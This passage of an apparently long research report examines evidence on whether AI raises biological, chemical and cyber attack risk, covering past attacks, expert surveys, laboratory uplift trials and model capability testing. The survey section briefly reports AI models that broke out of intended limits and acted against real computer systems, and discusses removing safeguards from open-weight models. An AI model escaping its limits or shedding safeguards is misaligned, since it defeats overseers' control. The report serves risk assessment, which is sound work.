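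Counting the steps in a task may also be a poor way to compare difficulty between chemistry and biology. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with biosecurity specialists, identifies contamination as the important difference. A trace of impurity usually does little harm in chemistry, but a stray microbe multiplies and can ruin a whole culture, and the person growing it may take weeks to understand what went wrong. A bomb-maker is likely to learn of a mistake sooner, whereas Aum's members repeatedly spread their biological material although it had shown no sign of working.

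A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera's essay exaggerates the skill involved, that a first-year university education covers much of it, and that Aum was exceptionally incompetent. The Oregon poisoning lends this some support, since a group with modest skills grew enough bacteria to make hundreds of people ill. But a common food-poisoning germ is much easier to produce than a weapon for mass killing. The skill needed varies with the organism, so any general claim about a tacit-knowledge barrier is doubtful.

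Anders Behring Breivik was interested in biological weapons and recommended them in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. He may have judged them too difficult or preferred explosives and guns. His bomb killed eight people, according to Rantt's *Radical Right Terrorists Are Usually Self-Radicalized*. The bombing and the shooting that followed killed 77 in total, according to AlphaGalileo's *15 year after the most massive terror attack in Norway ever*. The bomb, whose chemistry Brent and McKelvey emphasise, therefore caused about a tenth of the deaths.

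Stepnogorsk had extensive written instructions and still needed visiting scientists. Brent and McKelvey could answer that an AI model is more like a visitor than a manual, because it responds to questions and helps correct mistakes. A good model might replace visitors who mostly explained things, but not those who mostly demonstrated techniques by hand, at least not through text. Histories of the plant don't establish which kind of help the visitors mostly gave, and the three further years of experiments suggest that a great deal of trial and error remained even after expert visits. Laboratory trials with volunteers can test more directly whether a model can replace such help.

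The historical evidence suggests that the need for tacit knowledge has slowed biological weapons programmes but would not stop every determined attacker. This obstacle may also weaken with time. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* calls the book's account of past programmes valuable but questions its optimism about future biotechnology. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make this knowledge easier to transfer.

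### Hacking before modern AI

On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding payment to release them. It reached more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst hit, although the attack did not specifically target it. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the software, which stopped it from spreading. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

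Britain's health department estimated that the WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million and led to 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to Postelnicu's *WannaCry attack cost the NHS an estimated £92m*. The figure covered lost patient care and extra computer support during and after the attack, but the department said it couldn't estimate the cost with certainty. A later study, described in Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*, put English hospitals' losses at £5.9 million. It found no increase in deaths, though the researchers said there was no good way to measure harm to patients.

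NotPetya, the Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to companies elsewhere, followed in June 2017 and did far more financial damage. It halted operations at the shipping company Maersk and interrupted production at the drug maker Merck. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a blog post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history and cites a damage estimate of $10 billion.

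The White House's $10 billion figure is much larger than the losses that companies disclosed. In *Malware Attacks Impact Operations and Bottom Line*, the Council on Foreign Relations put disclosed losses at $1.2 billion in late 2017 and expected the real total to be much higher. Later figures for six of the biggest corporate victims add up to about $2.3 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion.

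Part of the gap may come from harm to companies that the software never infected. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared customers of the affected firms with similar companies that had no such supplier. It found that the damage to customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more. Banks escaped direct damage and could lend to companies short of cash. The same economists warned in Liberty Street Economics that an attack that also disabled banks could have been much worse.

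NotPetya's $10 billion cost is ten times the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, but only about 0.01% of the world's annual output. Hackers could therefore already do damage on a global scale without modern AI, but neither outbreak caused deaths on anything like a catastrophic scale.

### The limits of case histories

There are too few cases for precise estimates. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the American letters. No terrorist biological attack in the past fifty years has killed 100 people, but that record can't reliably distinguish a 2% annual risk from one a hundred times smaller. Even at 2% a year, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of fifty years without such an attack.

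The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, which could make weapons look easier to build than they are. Plots that intelligence services stopped and never disclosed are missing too, and some of those plotters may have been more capable than Aum. The Oregon poisoning might have been recorded as an accident if the commune had not broken up. Governments also withhold information. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI risks, says that important evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face remains confidential to prevent misuse.

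Secrecy can also lead to overestimates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that Iraq would give chemical or biological weapons to terrorists, and the United States went to war in 2003 over weapons Iraq did not have. Bergen treats this as a warning against exaggeration, but still thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably give terrorists new abilities. Terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks, Bergen and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject.

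A lack of skill can't fully explain why biological attacks are extremely rare, since American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related subjects every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. None of these past cases involved AI, so we can't use them to estimate how many untrained people who want to kill would succeed if AI supplied part of the expertise.

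## What national-security practitioners and forecasters expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how 111 specialists expect AI to change these risks. The survey, for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and intelligence officials.

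IST found respondents through its professional networks and suggestions from participants. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to anyone who finished, and about a third did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue, and everyone in it was based in the United States. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt pressure to sound respectable.

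The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in the project. It also paid for the Federation of American Scientists' study. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. A funder can still influence a survey through the choice of topics, and this project set out to measure views on loss of control, one of the funder's main concerns.

### Misuse and loss of control

When IST asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually handing over decisions to AI tied at 39%. Misuse therefore ranked well above loss of control, but the misuse option covered several very different kinds of attack, and broad options tend to attract more votes than narrow ones.

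The respondents nevertheless gave a median estimate of a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. The published results don't include a comparable estimate for misuse.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, because "outside human control" could mean anything from an AI agent that briefly ignores its instructions to a system that nobody can switch off. Soon after the survey closed, several incidents became public in which AI models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems, so on a loose reading the event had already happened.

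Answers to another question suggest that most respondents were thinking of harms short of a disaster. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% put the chance at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The catastrophe question didn't separate misuse from loss of control, so the answers don't show which risk worried respondents more.

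IST then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third (35%) said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to say. Among people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. The survey's foreword calls this a majority of respondents, but only 56 people gave both answers, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, and since one range ran from 1% to just under 5%, their estimates could have been above or below their limits. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly put the risk above the level they found acceptable.

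Help to rival states came up mostly as a military question. Respondents ranked the loss of America's technological lead to an adversary's AI third among their military concerns, behind decisions too fast for human commanders and weapons that kill without human authorisation. Of the respondents, who were all on the American side, 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would lower it.

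### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered a separate set of questions on hacking. Of these, 57% expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers, although 88% expected it to significantly improve or transform defence. Both can be true if AI helps attackers sooner than defenders. Among their top three challenges, 70% listed attacks that outpace defenders' responses and 68% listed easier entry for less skilled attackers. In written comments, several expected AI mainly to exploit existing weaknesses, above all at water companies, rural power suppliers and other operators with little money for security.

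Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Just over half (52%) thought AI favoured attackers, 24% saw a rough balance and 12% thought it favoured defenders. They worried more about biology than chemistry, with 64% very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen dual-use problems in biology, against 41% for chemistry. About 70% said that AI had already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. In their comments, respondents returned to the dispute over tacit knowledge. Most accepted that AI could help design a pathogen, but one objected that design was "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens in a lab".

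These majorities are uncertain because so few people responded. The 57% on hacking is 24 people, and the 52% on chemical and biological weapons is 13. Even if IST had picked the respondents at random, the margins of error would be about 15 and 20 percentage points. On chemical and biological weapons, the gap between the two sides is more informative than the majority, since 13 people thought attackers would gain and only three thought defenders would.

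### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found a question it could check within months, unlike forecasts about 2050. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows what share of novices they expected to complete all three core tasks.

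| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high, and the trial found no statistically significant difference between novices with and without AI. The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts. This could be chance, since there were only 17 of them and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between the groups of forecasters. The virologists' larger mistake was to overrate the novices. They expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters did, a rise of about a third compared with a doubling.

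The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as misuse. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the people answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

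Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change the risk. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% on the assumption that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A result in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% risk, while experts, states and accidents account for the other 0.2. If novices become five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.7%, or to 1.2% if they become ten times as likely. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but their answers fit the view that novices' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk.

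Specialists overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, but in an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute they underestimated how soon it would do well on a test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

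Based on the earlier answers, the risk should have risen to about 1.5% once o3 passed the test. Yet the 77 people in the later study, who answered after that result, still gave a median of 0.3%. The two studies had different participants and slightly different questions. Even so, people may be poor at predicting how a hypothetical event would change their beliefs. The same doubt applies to the link between a fivefold uplift and a doubled risk.

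The experts in the earlier study were optimistic about countermeasures. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A wider panel of AI experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland consulted 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts assessed 24 AI risks for the next five years.

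On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. For AI systems that pursue unintended goals, the figures were about 17% and 9%. Weapons and cyberattacks was also the most common choice when experts picked their three greatest concerns from 24 options, although only 26.8% chose it. The panel's ranking therefore broadly agrees with that of the American practitioners.

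A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, some 15 times the 0.3% in the outbreak forecasts. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the questions. Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would come close to qualifying even if it killed no one. Their category also covered autonomous weapons.

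The two studies also summarised their answers differently, since Saeri and colleagues reported means and the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. If nine people answer 0.3% and a tenth answers 50%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 5.3%.

The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic measures. The format may have encouraged this, because the experts had to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and few people would assign a level as little as 0.1 points. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. They add that worried experts may have been more likely to take part, and that people with a record of accurate forecasts tend to give extreme outcomes much lower odds than subject specialists do.

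### How far to trust the numbers

Agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some people worked on more than one of them. Tkeshelashvili was a contributing author on the MIT study. Two of the four people who wrote the IST survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute and helped write its 2025 study.

Security officials also estimate probabilities poorly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true less than 60% of the time. They also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. When different officials judged two opposite versions of the same claim, the average probabilities added to 110% instead of 100%. They were even more overconfident when forecasting than when judging current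 facts.

That study measured quick intuitions, which may be worse than considered analysis, but IST's respondents also had to answer quickly, with more than 70 questions in 30 to 50 minutes. Simply scaling down their estimates wouldn't correct for the bias, because officials were also too confident that statements were false. Statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time.

Earlier forecasts about weapons of mass destruction can be checked against what happened. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 specialists about the next ten years. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 29%, of an attack with a bomb that scatters radioactive material at 40%, and of a major biological or chemical attack at more than 30%, according to AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005). No nuclear,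 radiological or major biological attack occurred in that period, but the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and arguably counts as a major chemical attack.

This outcome is only weak evidence that the specialists judged badly. If the three risks were independent, their figures implied a nearly 30% chance that none of the three attacks would happen. A commission set up by the US Congress made a bolder forecast that did worse. In December 2008 it predicted that terrorists would probably use a biological or nuclear weapon within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. No such attack with mass casualties took place.

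Surveys are good evidence of what respondents worry about, but weak evidence of how often catastrophes will happen. Officials' worries influence which defences governments pay for, whether or not they are correct. People who share a worry can still disagree about policy. In IST's survey, 38% of respondents wanted a balance between speed and safety in AI development, and the rest were split almost evenly between favouring speed and favouring safety.

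## Experiments on how much AI helps people with biology

Experiments can measure some things that researchers can only ask about in a survey. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other can use only the internet.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants chose their own group, the most able might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't separate their ability from the model's help. Scorers should also be blinded, meaning they don't know which group the work came from, because a scorer who expects AI to help may mark its users generously. Researchers can't blind participants, who always know whether they have a chatbot. Careful teams also register their main measure of success in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks most striking.

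The first well-known studies, both published in January 2024, measured only written plans or answers. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models used in both studies are long obsolete. By mid-2026 about a dozen controlled trials of AI help with biology were public, but most still measured written plans or answers, and only a few put people in a laboratory.

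### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone.

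The trial had five harmless tasks. Participants could choose which to attempt at any time, but some became available only after success in an earlier one. Three formed the core sequence, which stood in for the main steps in making a virus. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and as many attempts as they liked, but no teacher. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

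The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute, and provides little evidence about how well safeguards work. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two coordinators who took no part in the scoring then mixed the samples from both groups, so the scorers couldn't tell which group a sample came from. The team lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial ended, but before the analysts learned who was in which group.

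| Share of participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| The core task with the most successes | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result fell far below the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, but it rests on very few people. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The statistical range is therefore wide, and AI might have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

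Active Site had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, in which case 75 people per group would have been enough. The actual completion rate was 6.6%, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By a standard formula, a trial would need 250 to 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from such a low base.

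The trial measured the absolute gain more precisely than the ratio. From the same counts, AI could plausibly have changed the completion rate by anything from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The models of mid-2025 therefore almost certainly did not enable typical novices to finish the sequence in eight weeks. They could still have doubled a small chance of finishing, and the earlier calculation of marginal risk shows that a doubling can matter if enough people try.

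Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these novices using these AI models.

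AI helped most clearly with the core task that most people completed. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants and was significant only among those who attended at least 35 sessions. Excluding the others could have distorted the comparison if AI had affected who left, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12. A more serious worry is that the team tested several tasks, so one of them might look significant by luck. However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, which suggests that AI got people further along even when they didn't finish.

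More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves this same core task, which Active Site had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor at the bench. The other two core tasks were far harder than the pilot tests had suggested. Specialists had misjudged the difficulty in both directions, which supports the view that the tacit-knowledge barrier varies a great deal from one skill to the next.

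An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons laboratory, suggested that AI helped more, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day task. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. On a second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded. Scientists also helped people who got stuck, so some of the successes were partly due to human teaching.

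Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and what the AI contributes. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any uplift is easy to see. Active Site's trial came close to using such tasks by accident, and it shows their drawback. If hardly anyone finishes with AI either, counting successes can't distinguish a useful model from a useless one, and the detailed records become the most informative part of the study.

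### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, which tests models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Novices worked through eight sets of biological questions and computing problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

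In the study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That is roughly three and a half times as accurate, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. The figure most often quoted from the study, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (with a range from 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

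The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, while Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the two are not directly comparable. The difference matters particularly when many people succeed without help. In the core task that 55% of the internet group completed, even perfect AI help could have raised the success rate only 1.8-fold. The actual odds ratio for that task was about 1.8, which is the fairer figure to compare with 4.16. In percentage points, the gain in that laboratory task (13.5) was slightly larger than the average gain on the computer tasks (about 12). The gap between computer and laboratory results is real, but much of its apparent size comes from comparing different measures.

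The computer study is also weaker as an experiment. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with AI and without it instead of being assigned at random. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, but the results for those six sets depend on the work of ten people. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did the longer computing problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

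Participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may have affected their performance. Someone who has just lost access to a chatbot may not try very hard with a search engine. Novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four sets with specialists' scores available, but the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

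In the one set where AI made no difference, the organisers had given every participant the scientific paper needed to solve the problem. Much of AI's benefit in the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right information. The models also often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, specialists 33% and novices with AI 25%. The novices must have failed to ask for good answers or to recognise them. They outscored the models on one general examination, but some participants had discovered that its questions were on the internet.

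Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes a newer trial that compares two models. Twenty people with no scientific education spent five hours writing a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They didn't know which model they had, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

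Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that Beam showed a slight safety advantage and that neither model gave novices material help.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis (2026) recommends asking which claims the measurements in each AI safety test support. The scores of zero in this experiment are informative, because people who get nowhere with a model can't have gained much from it. Beam's supposed advantage is uninformative because it would nearly vanish without one high scorer. The experiment also had no internet-only group, so nobody can tell how that person would have done with a search engine. Beam also refuses dangerous biological requests more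 often than most open models. If refusals lowered its users' scores, the result partly reflects safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights could try to remove.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The obvious explanation is that text can't teach people delicate manual work. Active Site's participants gave this some support, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone do a task seems to convey what a written answer leaves out. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

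But the models' advice was often wrong too. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial on behalf of SecureBio and RAND. They looked at how participants chose the materials and method for one core task, a planning step on which success depended. Someone with a good enough model could have done this step entirely on a computer.

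In the AI group, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Their notebooks show that many had ordered several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Poor lab technique was therefore a smaller obstacle than the ordering figures alone suggested.

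If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well were probably also more careful in the lab. Even so, the reanalysis traces a large part of the failure to planning rather than lab work. This fits the original trial, where this was the only one of the five tasks that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues observed that the AI users ordered their first materials sooner, but no more accurately.

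A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person who needs it. Specialists write most test questions, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. A novice may leave out an important fact or not notice that the reply is nonsense. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have commented on one. During the Los Alamos team's preparations, a model with vision and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. People who can see the machine will notice that mistake, but they are less likely to notice a wrong choice of material.

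More practice with AI might therefore help, but there is little evidence for this. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were no more likely to complete the one task that the team could analyse in this way. That comparison can't settle whether practice helps, because people may use the models heavily when they are struggling as well as when they are skilled. A trial that randomly assigned some novices to much longer training could settle it.

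These explanations have different consequences for risk. Better models will remove mistakes in planning, and better prompting or more helpful software could close the gap between the help a model can give and the help a novice gets from it. If the remaining obstacle is manual skill, improvement will come more slowly, perhaps through video guidance or laboratory robots. The reanalysis suggests the first kind of obstacle was larger than the headline result implied, at least in one task.

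### Whether help to experts matters more

Some critics think that trials with novices study the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, so a better model should help experts before it helps beginners. On this view, a policy that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will react too late. They also point out that the people behind past attacks often had training, including the senior members of Aum Shinrikyo and the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

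Help to novices may still add more risk than help to experts, because there are far more novices. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could. The United States has about 340 million people, of whom perhaps 300,000 have a doctorate in biology or a related subject. That gives 340 people who would use such a weapon in the whole population, and 0.3 among those with doctorates. For help to experts to add more risk, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by over a thousand times as many percentage points as a novice's. This is possible if novices' success rate stays close to zero, as it nearly did in Active Site's core sequence, but it stops being plausible once novices succeed fairly often.

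The two positions can be reconciled, because one concerns timing and the other the eventual size of the risk. Trials with experts can give an early warning even if novices turn out to be the larger danger. People with some university biology fall between these groups and are much more numerous than professional researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that they may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can judge its answers. Active Site found no sign that participants with more experience of biology benefited more, but it could check this for only one task, and everyone in the trial had relatively little experience.

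Almost all the evidence on experts comes from written exercises rather than laboratory work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI helped biologists with doctorates more than it helped students, though chance could explain the difference. Anthropic has since run its own trials with doctoral-level biologists. In 2026, those who used its models wrote plans that earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic has an interest in the results of tests on its own models, but this finding was unwelcome for the company.

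No public trial seems to have compared experts with and without AI at a laboratory bench. One reason is that experts differ so much. A virologist with 20 years of practice and a recent graduate may both count as experts, and in a small trial chance could put most of the veterans in one group. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each expert's own performance on two matched tasks, one done with AI and one without, with half of the experts starting with AI. The method fails if the first task teaches something useful for the second, so the tasks have to be similar in difficulty but different in content, which is hard to arrange.

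Experts are also harder to recruit than novices, and their most important work is harder to score. Novices can be scored on whether they complete a standard task, but an expert who attempts something new may make progress that the marking scheme didn't anticipate. In lessons published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of Active Site's researchers calls for starting pilot studies now on how much AI helps experts. The researcher adds that these studies would need closer oversight, because a realistic test of experts could itself produce dangerous knowledge.

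### What trials of 2025 models say about later ones

The results for people without AI go out of date slowly, so later trials can use them as a baseline. Five of 76 novices completed the core sequence using only the internet. The results for people with AI depend on the models they used. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial today would probably find more uplift, and the upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to the models of late 2026.

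How much more is unclear, because newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe a test by the biotechnology company Gamow Labs in which the best AI agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria when choosing a laboratory's next experiment. Short hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Many tests also rely on tidy images from scientific papers, but ordinary laboratory evidence is messier, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out.

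The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that would have mattered with any model. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to combine the steps into one continuous project. This made their work easier than an attacker's would be. But participants worked for hourly pay with a completion bonus, and they could not study outside their sessions or ask strangers for advice online. A determined person could take years and use any source of help. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, so the completion rates are a poor estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

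New trials could replace some of this guesswork, but they are slow. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during that time. Once the participants are in the laboratory, testing an extra model adds little to the cost. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year with several models at once, and using the results to check the quicker computer tests that companies run before each release. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but the trials are at an early stage.

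A company that hosts its model can still tighten its safeguards if a worrying result arrives months after launch, but nobody can undo an open-weight release, so those models have to be tested before they are released. Developers usually leave only a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, which is rarely enough for a laboratory trial that takes months to prepare and eight weeks to run.

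## Tests of what models can do in hacking, biology and chemistry

Developers and governments can test a model in hours or days, instead of months, by giving the task to the model itself rather than to human volunteers. Such a test measures what the model can do when asked. It doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't. The lack of a comparison matters less in hacking, where a capable model can carry out the attack itself, than in biology and chemistry, where somebody still has to do the physical work.

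### From hacking exercises to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Many of its hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to reach a hidden piece of text. AISI grades the exercises by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from less than a year for apprentice-level tasks to usually more than ten years for expert-level tasks.

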